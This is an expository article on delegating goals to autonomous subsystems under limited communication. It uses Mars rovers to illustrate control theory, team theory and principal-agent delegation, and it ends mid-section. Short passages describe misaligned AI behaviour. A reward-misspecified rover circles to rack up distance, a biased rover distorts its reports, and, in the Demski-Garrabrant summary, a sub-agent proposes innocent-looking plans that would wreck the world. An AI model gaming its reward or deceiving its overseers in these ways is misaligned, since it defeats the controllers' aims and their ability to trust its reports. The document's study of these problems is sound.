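# Delegating Goals to Autonomous Subsystems under Limited Communication

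## What it means to delegate a goal under limited communication

Delegating a goal means giving a person or machine an objective and letting them choose how to achieve it. Shareholders do this with managers, and space agencies do it with distant machines. When the two sides cannot always communicate, the delegator cannot correct every mistake as it happens, so someone must decide beforehand how much of the work to specify. Economists have written about this problem since the 1950s, and it has reappeared in artificial intelligence research, where the AI system may one day understand the task better than whoever assigned it.

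A Mars rover and the engineers who direct it from Earth illustrate each part of the problem. The engineers are the *controller*, the person or part of a system that assigns goals to other parts. The rover is the *subsystem*, which receives a goal and chooses its own actions to pursue it. The radio link between them is the *channel*. The *system objective* is what the engineers ultimately want, such as doing as much science as possible before the rover breaks down. The *delegated goal* is what they send the rover on a given morning, such as a point on the map to reach by the afternoon. Reaching that point is useful only because of what is there, so the delegated goal is already a step removed from the system objective.

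*Local information* is whatever a subsystem can observe or remember without asking the controller or its peers. The rover can see the ground in front of its cameras and measure the slip of its own wheels. The rover and its engineers each have information the other needs, and the channel limits how much they can share. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a month of record driving by NASA's Perseverance rover. The rover's navigation software detects only the shape of the terrain, so a person has to mark sand traps and any other danger that shape does not reveal. The rover also cannot work out its own position on a map made from orbit.

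### Data rate, delay and availability

A channel can fall short in data rate, in delay or in availability, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Data rate limits how much the controller learns and how much detail it can send back. Rovers transmit to orbiters at up to 2 megabits per second, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, but only while an orbiter is overhead. From February to May 2026, the three orbiters in regular relay service together relayed about 3,190 megabits a day. A 200-metre drive by Perseverance produces more than 250 megabytes (2,000 megabits) of navigation images. Sending them all would use nearly two thirds of the daily total, and a second rover, Curiosity, uses the same orbiters. The Perseverance team therefore usually retrieves only one image pair in five.

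Communication delay depends on distance. Light takes about 3 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth when the planets are closest and 22.4 minutes when they are farthest apart. A better antenna can carry more data but does not reduce this delay.

Availability describes when the channel works. Mars's rotation blocks a rover's view of Earth for about 12 hours a day. Engineers routinely send commands to Perseverance each Martian morning, according to *Telecommunications* by JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. The practical wait for new instructions is therefore often a day, however quickly the signal travels. Every two years, the Sun also comes between the planets. Thompson (2025) wrote in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762* that one such period would last from 27 December to 20 January, and that Curiosity's team avoids sending commands through the Sun in case they arrive scrambled.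 The team had sent the plan for those weeks well in advance.

Communication also takes time away from driving. Perseverance generally has to stand still during a communication pass, so its planners often deleted the midday pass to get a longer drive.

### When the answer comes too late

Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes and the rover moves at 4 centimetres per second, slightly below Perseverance's top speed of 4.2. Its cameras detect a dark patch ahead, and it sends a picture to Earth with a question. Even if someone replies at once, the answer arrives 2 × 20 × 60 = 2,400 seconds after the rover sends the question. In that time the rover travels 2,400 × 0.04 = 96 metres. If the patch is 10 metres away, the rover reaches it after 250 seconds, when the question is about a fifth of the way to Earth.

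In general, a controller at one-way delay *τ* can influence an event only if the event lasts longer than 2*τ* plus the time the controller needs to decide. A faster event requires a decision made locally or in advance.

The rover could avoid the danger by stopping to wait for a reply, but it would cover far less ground. During the campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe, planners never had more than 4.25 hours of driving time in a Martian day. At an unbroken 4 centimetres per second, a rover would cover 612 metres in that time. If it halted after every 10 metres for a 40-minute exchange, it would cover 60. Stopping also works only when the event can be paused, and a rover already sliding down a slope cannot stop the slide while it waits for advice.

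None of this yet forces the engineers to hand over a goal. They could send a rule for every event they can think of.

### From a command to a broad aim

Instructions differ in how much they settle in advance. The examples below are invented, though the first three resemble things that Perseverance's planners do.

| Form | What the controller sends | Example for the rover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | An exact action | Drive 5 metres straight ahead and stop. |
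| Conditional plan | Actions tied to observations that the controller foresaw | If the wheels slip badly, back up 1 metre and stop; otherwise continue. |
| Target state | A condition to bring about by any permitted means | Be within 3 metres of this waypoint by mid-afternoon. |
| Reward | A score for outcomes, which the subsystem tries to raise | One point per metre of progress towards the delta, minus ten per metre of heavy slip. |
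| Broad aim | An outcome of wide scope, with the means and most intermediate goals left open | Find out whether this delta ever supported life. |

A typical day's drive mixes several of these. The planners choose the path for up to the first 30 metres, using a three-dimensional model they build from the rover's latest images. After that they set waypoints about 120 metres apart, and the rover finds its own way between them. They also draw keep-out zones on the map. These zones reduce the rover's *discretion*, meaning the set of actions it may choose without permission.

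A conditional plan can work even when the planners do not know where the rover is. On some days they had to write a new drive before any data from the previous one had come in. The rover might have reached the end of its route, never left the start, or left the route to avoid an obstacle. The planners had the rover store a number recording which leg of the route it was on. The new plan repeated the old one with extra legs at the end, and the rover checked the number and resumed from that leg. Rankin and colleagues credit this method with a drive of 699.9 metres over three Martian days. But it worked because the planners could list the possibilities in advance, and a conditional plan has no branch for a situation they did not foresee.

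A target state handles some surprises, since any safe path to the waypoint will do, but it doesn't specify what to do if the waypoint turns out to be a bad place to go. A reward ranks the alternatives, including outcomes its designers didn't foresee, though it may rank those badly. A broad aim covers nearly everything and takes far fewer bits to send than a day of steering commands. This saves less than it seems to, because the machine must already have on board whatever the message leaves out. For example, "Find out whether this delta ever supported life" is useful only to a machine that already has some notion of what counts as evidence and how much wheel wear an answer justifies.

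### Coordination loss and divergence

A subsystem with a goal of this kind may do badly because it lacked information or because it pursued the wrong thing. *Coordination loss* is the shortfall that missing information causes when all parts share the same objective. *Divergence* is a difference between what a subsystem pursues and what the system objective requires, and either problem can occur without the other.

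Perseverance's drive on the last day of a three-day weekend plan in March 2022 is an example of coordination loss. The route ran through a narrow corridor between two crater rims, both of which the planners had marked as keep-out zones. After about 470 metres without a position fix, the rover's position estimate was so uncertain that the software could find no path sure to miss both zones. The rover stopped after 14 metres that day, having driven more than 200 on each of the two previous days. The planners had expected this. The rover's goal did not conflict with theirs, but it lacked a position fix. People on Earth can supply one by matching the rover's images to the orbital map, but none was due until after the weekend.

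Divergence between a subsystem's goal and what its engineers want can persist even when communication is perfect. If engineers want a rover to hurry to the delta but reward it for every metre it drives, it may find a flat patch of ground and drive in circles. Even with an instant, unlimited channel and a full account of what the engineers had in mind, it would keep circling because it is still rewarded for the distance it drives.

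With such a channel, the engineers would notice the divergence within minutes and rewrite the reward, so it would do little harm. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook on the economics of delegation, make the same point about people: if an agent has different aims but no private information, a contract can control the agent perfectly. Limited communication therefore causes coordination loss directly, whereas divergence can arise without it but does lasting harm mostly where the controller cannot see what is happening or cannot respond in time.

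Subsystems that have diverged from the system objective can look the same from outside as subsystems that share it but cannot communicate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, describes two driverless cars that each choose between an autobahn and a seafront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to each car and the seafront 2, but if both take the autobahn, each loses 3 to congestion. The autobahn is worth more to each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. Splitting up would have given them an average of 4. If the system objective is that average, both cars have diverged from it, and a radio link would not help because each already knows everything relevant. The same jam could form between cars that were willing to split up but had no way to settle which should take which road, and in that case a single message would prevent it.

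Sourbut and colleagues also separate a machine's preferences from its competence, and want measures of the two that can vary independently. This allows for failures that are neither coordination loss nor divergence. For example, a car may have the right objective and all the data but still miscalculate the route.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists took up coordination loss and divergence in that order. Laffont and Martimort trace the early work to the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972. In that theory, information is scattered among the members of a firm, but they all share the same objective, so the only question is how to manage the flow of information. Incentive theory begins when the objectives conflict as well. In the *principal-agent problem*, a principal engages an agent to act on her behalf and cannot observe what he does. The Royal Swedish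 Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives a simple model, with a shareholder as the principal and a manager as the agent. The agent chooses an effort *a*, which costs him *c*(*a*), and the principal receives *b*(*a*) + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. Leaving aside the cost of risk, the jointly best effort maximises *b*(*a*) − *c*(*a*), and if the principal could see *a* she would simply pay for that effort. She sees only the result, so she cannot tell whether a poor one is due to low effort or bad luck. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. In the related problem of hidden knowledge, the agent knows something about the task or its cost that the principal does not.

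The principal could collect reports and issue orders, so it is less obvious why she should let the agent decide anything. One reason is that the reports contain more information than the channel can carry. The survey *Can the Theory of Incentives Explain Decentralization?* lists three conditions that are each sufficient to make decentralised decisions optimal: limits on communication, renegotiation (the parties can rewrite a contract later) and collusion (agents strike deals among themselves).

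The analogy with machines is loose in one respect, because a manager brings his own interests to the job, while a rover has only those its builders put there, on purpose or by mistake. An engineer therefore has to explain how the rover's interests could differ at all from what its builders want.

### Robust delegation and subsystem alignment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from that position, with a builder who decides exactly what the helper will be. They study agents that are part of the world they act on, and so can build successors, alter themselves and contain parts that work against one another. They use *robust delegation* to mean a special principal-agent problem, in which an initial agent wants to make a more intelligent successor that will reliably serve the initial agent's goals. The initial agent has all the power in the sense that it designs the successor,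 but the successor has all the power in the sense that it is much more intelligent.

Demski and Garrabrant's web article *Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes three forms of the problem. People may want to build an AI system they can trust to help them. An agent may want to trust its future selves. Or an AI system may have to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but that it can still trust. In each form, the initial agent may be unable to write down exactly what it wants. It also needs the successor to act with some autonomy, since a helper whose every step needs checking saves no work. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a trip to a new city, where a traveller plans the driving route but not each footstep, and trusts a later self to manage the rest.

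The engineers on Earth cannot approve each of the rover's steps because approval would come too late. The initial agent, by contrast, might not understand the successor's step even with unlimited time to study it, so faster communication would not help.

*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of getting something made of parts to act as one agent, without the parts working against it or each other. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent that wants only to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that look like ordinary business but would wreck the world for extra profit. Such sub-agents can also arise by accident, from a search that nobody intended to produce them. A rover poses a problem of robust delegation if we treat it as a helper that people built and sent away, and one of subsystem alignment if we treat it as part of a mission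 that includes those people. Demski and Garrabrant don't draw a strict line between the two problems either, and treat both as subproblems of embedded agency.

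## What limited communication costs when the goals agree

Coordination loss is easiest to measure in simple models. Control theorists have calculated how many bits a controller needs to stabilize an unstable machine, and economists how much two colleagues lose when they cannot share information.

### One bit for each doubling

Take a machine whose state is a single number *x*, such as its distance off course. Each time step multiplies *x* by a growth factor *a*, and the controller adds a correction *u*:

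*x*(*t* + 1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

If |*a*| is greater than 1, an uncorrected error grows without limit. A sensor on the machine measures *x* exactly, but the channel from the sensor to the controller carries only *R* bits per step.

Suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies somewhere in an interval of width *L*. With *R* bits the sensor can divide the interval into 2^*R* equal slices and name the one that contains *x*, which cuts the uncertainty to *L*/2^*R*. Then the machine moves, and the slice stretches by a factor of |*a*|. The correction can shift the slice towards zero but cannot make it narrower. After a full step the width is |*a*|·*L*/2^*R*, so it shrinks only if 2^*R* is greater than |*a*|, or

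*R* > log₂|*a*|

This is the *data-rate theorem*. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, use a counting argument to explain why a better code would not get around it. A controller with *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* states, so it can choose among at most 2^*n* responses, and the faster the system expands, the more responses the controller needs.

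With *a* = 3 the threshold is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits per step. One bit halves the uncertainty and the machine then triples it, so the interval grows by half at every step. If it starts 2 units wide, it is about 115 wide after ten steps. Two bits cut the uncertainty to a quarter before the machine triples it, so the interval shrinks by a quarter at every step and is about 0.11 wide after ten.

Real machines also suffer disturbances. If each step adds a disturbance of at most *w*, two bits are still enough for *a* = 3, but the error settles within 4*w* of zero instead of shrinking to nothing. At 4*w*, the stretching and the new disturbance exactly cancel the gain from the message. Disturbances with no upper limit are harder to handle, because one will eventually push *x* outside any interval the controller expects. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits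 to stabilize a linear system* that a fixed set of messages is still enough if very large disturbances are rare enough. The smallest sufficient number of messages is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one, which is four when *a* = 3. When *a* is at least 1 but less than 2, one bit per step is enough. Most of the time the sensor uses that bit to report the sign of *x*. At scheduled moments it instead reports whether *x* has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds *x* again.

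The logarithm counts how many times an error doubles in one step, so the theorem's condition amounts to a little more than one bit per doubling. A machine whose errors double every second needs little more than one bit per second, and a Mars rover's radio can send 2 million bits per second. Data rate alone will therefore seldom rule out remote control. But the theorem gives only the rate needed to keep the error bounded, and keeping it small takes a higher rate.

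A machine with several state variables has several growth factors, the eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of the matrix that describes its motion. The controller then needs

*R* > Σ log₂|*λ*ᵢ|, summed over every |*λ*ᵢ| > 1

Growth factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 require about 2.17 bits per step. The 0.5 adds nothing to this total because that part of the error shrinks without correction.

All this assumes that the controller knows the subsystem's growth factor, *a*. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, studied controllers that know *a* only to within some margin *ε* and do not learn it as they go. If *a* lies somewhere between 2.65 and 3.35, their formula requires 1.88 bits per step. A controller that knew *a* was 3.35, the worst value in that range, would need only 1.74. If the margin reaches 1, no data rate is enough. Even a controller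 that reads *x* perfectly can then mispredict the next state by as much as *x* itself, so it cannot be sure of shrinking *x*.

### Noisy channels and anytime capacity

Channels also lose or garble messages. Engineers usually rate a noisy channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can make errors as rare as desired if the receiver is willing to wait. Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that a Shannon capacity above log₂|*a*| isn't enough to guarantee stability.

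In their counterexample, the growth factor is 1.5, and each message is a number of unlimited precision that has a 50% chance of being lost. The Shannon capacity is infinite, because one number that gets through can carry any amount of information. The controller cancels the whole error whenever a message arrives, but the error grows by half whenever one is lost. A run of *i* losses has probability 0.5^*i* and multiplies the squared error by 2.25^*i*. The product is 1.125^*i*, which grows with *i*, so the average squared error increases without limit. The average size of the error stays bounded, however, because 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1. Whether this channel is good enough depends on how much the user minds rare, very large errors.

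The underlying difficulty is that an unstable machine magnifies old mistakes. If the controller misreads a message and never finds out, the resulting error keeps growing. It therefore has to go on revising its estimates of past messages, and the chance that an old mistake survives has to fall fast enough to outrun the growth. Sahai and Mitter define the *anytime capacity* *C*(*α*) as the highest rate at which, for every delay *d*, the chance of a remaining mistake in any message at least *d* steps old is below *K*·2^(−*αd*), for some constant *K*. To keep the average of |*x*|^*η* bounded, the channel must satisfy

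*C*(*η*·log₂|*a*|) ≥ log₂|*a*|

The exponent *η* is how heavily the user penalises large errors. In the counterexample, the average squared error (*η* = 2) requires *α* = 1.17, but no code can achieve an *α* above 1 because the last *d* messages are all lost with probability 2^(−*d*).

Watching the machine over the same unreliable channel is much easier than controlling it. If another controller keeps the machine steady, an observer's wrong guess doesn't affect the next state, and the observer's average squared error stays finite. So a link that is good enough for monitoring a subsystem may be too poor for steering it.

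In the second part of their study, Sahai and Mitter let two machines share one channel that loses 40% of its bits. One machine's errors grow by about 27% per step and the other's by 3.5%. Together the machines need 0.39 bits per step, which is below the channel's Shannon capacity of 0.6. But the machine whose errors grow faster needs very reliable delivery, and if all bits wait in the same queue, the channel can carry only 0.38 bits per step that reliably. Giving that machine's bits priority solves the problem without adding capacity.

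### Delay and the loops to close locally

Delay adds to the error even when the data rate is ample. Suppose that each step adds a disturbance of up to *w* and that the controller has heard nothing about the last *d* steps. The newest disturbance has not yet grown, the one before has grown by a factor of *a*, and so on back to the oldest, which has grown by *a*^(*d*−1). Added together, they can produce an error of

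*w*(1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*d*−1)) = *w*(*a*^*d* − 1)/(*a* − 1)

For *a* = 1.2, the error is about 26*w* with a delay of *d* = 10 steps and about 187*w* with a delay of 20. With *a* = 1, the disturbances simply add up, so the error is 10*w* for the shorter delay and 20*w* for the longer one. With *a* = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5*w*, however long the delay.

A parked rover is stable and can wait a day for instructions. A moving rover's estimate of its own position behaves roughly like *a* = 1, since small slips accumulate as it drives. An occasional fix from Earth keeps the error tolerable. The tilt of a craft balancing on its thrusters might double every second if uncorrected. It would double 2,400 times during a 40-minute exchange with Earth, so the loop that keeps the craft upright has to run on board.

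Delay and data rate also interact. *Interplay Between Transmission Delay, Average Data Rate, and Performance* (2017) reports simulations with delays of zero to four steps, in which a longer delay raised the data rate needed for any given level of performance. As the performance target became looser, the required rates all fell towards the same minimum for stability, which suggests that delay mainly reduces accuracy in that model.

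Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, derived a formula that separates the two costs when *a* = 1. The worst error is at least

*T* + 1/(2^*R* − 1)

times the largest disturbance, where *T* is the delay in steps, less any advance warning. With a delay of ten steps, raising the rate from one bit per step to ten lowers this bound from 11 to 10.001. Halving the delay and staying at one bit lowers it to 6. If the warning is longer than the delay, *T* counts as zero and only the data rate matters.

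Their main example is a mountain biker. The rider feels a bump only after the wheel hits it, so the response must be fast, even if it is crude. The rider can see a bend well ahead, so that response can be slow and accurate. Human eye movements divide the work similarly. The nerve that carries head-movement signals has about 20,000 thick, fast fibres, and the reflex it drives acts in about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, and tracking by sight takes about 100 milliseconds. The difference shows when a person waves a hand in front of their still head, because the hand blurs at one or two cycles per second. If they shake their head instead, the hand blurs only above about 20 cycles per second.

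Nakahira and colleagues also had people steer along a trail on a screen, with motor-driven bumps in the wheel, bends in the trail, or both. People's errors with both were similar to the sum of their errors with each alone, though the correlation was moderate (0.57). This supports the idea that a fast layer and a slow layer can work together without interfering with each other, at least when the bumps and bends are small and unrelated.

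Engineers arrived at the same arrangement for spacecraft. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes three layers that recur in very different systems. A slow layer chooses goals, a faster one plans a path to them, and the fastest keeps the machine on the path with simple calculations it can repeat quickly. The planning layer sends the path to the fastest layer, which sends back how far the machine has strayed from it. Matni and colleagues assume idealised dynamics without disturbances and list the systematic treatment of uncertainty in layered systems as an open problem.

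A designer can therefore decide what to delegate by comparing the time an error takes to double with the time the controller takes to respond. If errors would double many times before the controller responds, the subsystem has to correct them itself. The controller, which often has a broader view, can keep decisions whose errors grow slowly and decisions it can anticipate.

### Two subsystems and one objective

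Subsystems can also lose by not hearing from each other, and Marschak and Radner's theory of teams offers a way to work out how much. Imagine two rovers that are to survey a crater together. Rover 1's local conditions make *θ*₁ the best time for it to start, and rover 2's make it *θ*₂. The rovers choose starting times *a*₁ and *a*₂, and it also matters that they start close together. The team wants to minimise

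(*a*₁ − *θ*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *θ*₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

where *k* is the importance of keeping in step. Each rover sees only its own *θ*. The two values are independent, with mean 0 (say, noon) and variance 1.

Rover 1 cannot know *a*₂, but it knows the rule that rover 2 follows, and under a symmetrical rule the average of *a*₂ is 0. The best choice of *a*₁ then satisfies (*a*₁ − *θ*₁) + *k*·*a*₁ = 0, so the best local rule is

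*a*₁ = *θ*₁/(1 + *k*)

and likewise for rover 2. Each rover moves only part of the way towards the time that suits it. Putting the rule back into the objective gives an expected cost of 2*k*/(1 + *k*). If both rovers knew both values, they would keep the same average time, (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)/2, but reduce the gap between them to (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(1 + 2*k*), and the expected cost would be 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*). At *k* = 1 the costs are 1 and 0.67. The difference of 0.33 is the value of communication, and it is the most the team should pay for a link.

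A one-way link reduces the expected cost by exactly half as much as a two-way link, for every value of *k*. If rover 1 can send its value to rover 2 but receives nothing back, the expected cost is *k*/(1 + *k*) + *k*/(1 + 2*k*).

| Importance of keeping in step (*k*) | Each rover ignores the other | Best local rule | One-way message | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
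| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 0.95 |

At *k* = 0.1 the rovers hardly need to coordinate, so a link helps very little. At *k* = 10 they do very badly if each chooses its start time independently, but a good rule agreed in advance removes about 95% of the loss that full communication could remove. As *k* grows further, the rule approaches a fixed appointment at noon. Conventions agreed before departure can therefore replace much of the later communication, if the designer knows roughly how *θ* varies.

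The best rule here is linear, meaning each action is a fixed multiple of what the rover observes. Radner proved this for a wide class of such problems, including ones with correlated observations, if the cost is quadratic and the uncertainties are normally distributed. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives a short version of the proof. Under the best linear rule, the remaining error is uncorrelated with what each member has observed. For normal distributions, uncorrelated also means independent, so a more complicated rule could not use the observations to reduce the error further. The theorem makes such teams easy to design, but it requires that no member's action affect what another member observes.

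### When actions carry messages

In 1968 Witsenhausen showed how much can change when one member's action affects what another observes. Lu and Li (2026) set out the problem in full in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. The state starts at a random value with mean 0 and, in the classic version, standard deviation 5. Subsystem A sees the state exactly and can push it. Subsystem B then sees the new state through noise of standard deviation 1 and can correct it. The team's penalty is 0.04 times the square of A's push plus the square of whatever remains after B's correction, which itself adds no penalty. A has no way to send B a message. If A could tell B the state, A would do nothing, B would cancel the state completely and the total penalty would be zero.

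Nonlinear rules can beat the best linear rule here, even though everything in the problem is linear, quadratic or normally distributed. The best linear rule has a cost of about 0.96. If A instead pushes every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, the cost falls to about 0.40. This takes more effort, but B only has to tell apart two values separated by ten standard deviations of noise, and it almost never gets them wrong. In effect, A uses the state to send B one bit. More elaborate rules do better still. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reached 0.167 by numerical search, the lowest cost known at the time.

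When A pushes a state of 1 up to 5, away from the target, it is communicating with the other subsystem, which has the same objective. Someone who watched only A might well conclude that it was pursuing the wrong goal. To tell coordination from divergence, an observer has to consider both an action's direct effect and the information it gives the other subsystems.

Lu and Li review work by other researchers, who found that the best linear rule can perform worse than a signalling rule by an arbitrarily large factor, for suitable values of the penalty on pushing and the spread of the state. Lu and Li also claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. A linear rule is always optimal if the standard deviation of the state is at most half that of the noise. Above that, it depends on the penalty on pushing. At a standard deviation of 5, the boundary lies at a penalty of about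 3.9, nearly a hundred times the classic value of 0.04, and it never exceeds 4 at any standard deviation. Below the boundary, they argue, no optimal rule can be described exactly within a very broad class of well-behaved functions. Their proof dates from October 2026 and still needs independent checking.

An engineer can still find a good rule. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that a planner can get as close to the optimum as desired by rounding the observations to a finite grid and solving the simplified problem. Witsenhausen's difficulty arises only because A has no easier way to inform B than through its actions. If a designer can add even a modest direct link, the subsystems have less reason to signal this way.

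### How hard it is to plan for separated subsystems

A designer who wants the best possible rules for a long task with many decisions and observations also has to compute them. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) analyzes how hard that is. In its model, a central planner writes a policy for each subsystem before the task begins. During the task, each subsystem sees only its own observations, and the reward depends on what all of them do.

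The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a subsystem has 14 possible observation histories over three steps. A policy chooses an action for each history, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, policies for one subsystem and about 268 million pairs of policies for two. Over ten steps there are 2,046 histories, and one subsystem has 2^2046 policies.

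A single decision-maker also faces long histories, but it can summarise them in a *belief state*, which lists the probability of each state of the world, and plan from that. Two subsystems that have seen different things have different beliefs, and each must also allow for what the other may have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of decentralised planning to this lack of a common belief state.

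Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Bernstein and colleagues extend the following standard results on fixed-length tasks.

| Who sees what | Complexity of finding the best plan |
| --- | --- |
| One decision-maker sees the whole state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One decision-maker sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
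| Two or more subsystems each see their own part | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

For separated subsystems, the best exact methods probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

In the proof, the planner has to decide whether a set of tiles can cover a huge square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. The environment shows each subsystem only its own position on the grid, and each names a tile for that position. The team is penalised if the two answers don't fit together. Since neither subsystem knows the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both policies contain the same complete and correct tiling. This can make the planning problem very large even when the task is short. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the two positions,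 but the policies must cover more than a million squares.

This rules out a general method that finds the best plan quickly for every team. Typical teams may be easier to plan for, since the tiling problem is deliberately about as tightly coupled as a task can be. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier classes of problem, such as those in which one subsystem's actions do not affect another's state or observations. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms for some useful tasks in which the subsystems work towards definite goals. Designers can often put a problem in one of these easier classes by giving each subsystem its own area of work and limiting the points where those areas meet.

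Communication makes planning easier only under certain conditions. If every subsystem's observations reach all the others immediately and without penalty, the subsystems again share a belief state and the problem becomes centralised. But Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they studied, probably because when messages carry a penalty, the planner must also work out when each one is worth sending. A modest link may therefore greatly improve a team's performance and still leave the best way to use it very hard to compute.

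## How much discretion to give a subsystem whose aims may differ

The subsystems in the models above all shared the system objective. When a subsystem's aims differ, the controller still needs the subsystem to act on what it knows, but the subsystem will use that knowledge partly for its own aims. The controller's simplest remedy is to permit some actions and forbid others. Economists have worked out which actions to permit in a few simple cases.

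### Holmström's delegation problem

Beginning in 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström formulated this choice mathematically in *On the Theory of Delegation* and related work. Only the subsystem observes the state of the world, *θ*. The controller wants the action to equal *θ*, but the subsystem prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*. The controller cannot pay the subsystem for choosing well, so it can only decide which actions to allow.

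A hypothetical rover drills into Martian rock. The best depth, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre. The rover can work out *θ* from its sensors, but the engineers on Earth can't. Its reward favours long cores, so the rover prefers to drill 10 centimetres deeper than *θ* (*b* = 0.1). The engineers' loss is the square of the distance between the actual depth and *θ*.

If the engineers choose a depth themselves, their best guess is half a metre, and the expected loss is the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12 or 0.0833. If they let the rover choose freely, it is always wrong by *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.0100. Letting the biased rover choose therefore removes 88% of the loss.

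The engineers can do a little better by forbidding the deepest holes. Suppose they set a maximum depth *d*. The rover drills to *d* whenever *θ* is above *d* − *b*, and over that range *θ* averages (*d* − *b* + 1)/2. The best maximum equals that average, which gives *d* = 1 − *b*, or 0.9. For any *θ* below 0.8 the limit makes no difference and the loss is still *b*². Above 0.8 the rover stops at 0.9, which is slightly too deep for some rocks and slightly too shallow for others. The expected loss is

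(1 − 2*b*)·*b*² + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

or 0.0087 at *b* = 0.1. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, credit Melumad and Shibano with the proof that no other set of permitted actions does better in this example.

### Asking the subsystem what it knows

The engineers could instead ask the rover for *θ* and choose the depth themselves. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this arrangement in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, sending a message uses no resources, and the sender can include as much detail as it likes. The receiver cannot check the message and acts on whatever it comes to believe.

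If the engineers believed every report, the rover would report *θ* + 0.1. They would learn to subtract 0.1, the rover would add more, and exact reports would become worthless, so the rover can only convey *θ* vaguely. At *b* = 0.1, the best workable arrangement is for the rover to report whether *θ* is below or above 0.3. The engineers then drill to the middle of the reported range, at 0.15 or 0.65. The rover gains nothing by misreporting, because at *θ* = 0.3 it prefers a depth of 0.4, halfway between the two. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, more than three times the loss from letting the rover choose the depth.

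So even a perfect radio link would carry less than one useful bit here, because in Crawford and Sobel's model the conflict of aims limits what messages can convey. The data-rate theorem concerns limits set by the channel.

In general the rover can use *N* categories, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The expected loss is then 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. With two or more categories, the second term is at least *b*², which is the loss under full delegation, so in this example full delegation has a lower expected loss whenever reports carry any information.

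| Bias (*b*) | Engineers guess | Engineers ask, then decide | Rover decides freely | Rover decides, up to 1 − *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Full delegation stops being worthwhile when the bias *b* passes 0.289, the standard deviation of *θ*. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a controller generally does better to delegate than to ask, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the controller's uncertainty. Halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss from delegation by three quarters but the loss from asking by only about half. With a limit on depth, delegation remains useful up to a bias of 0.5, where the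 limit falls to half a metre and the rover has no real choice left.

Delegation works here only if the engineers keep their promise not to intervene. Once the rover chooses 0.7, they can infer that *θ* is 0.6 and will want to stop it early. But a rover that expected this would disguise its choices, and the engineers would again have only vague reports. A long communication delay makes the promise easy to keep. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the controller worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

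Crawford and Sobel's result applies to a subsystem that chooses its reports for their effect on the decision. Engineers can avoid this problem by having a separate program, with no goal concerning the depth, send the raw sensor readings, an option employers often lack. The rover's bias then does not affect the readings, and only the data rate and the delay limit communication.

### Formal and real authority

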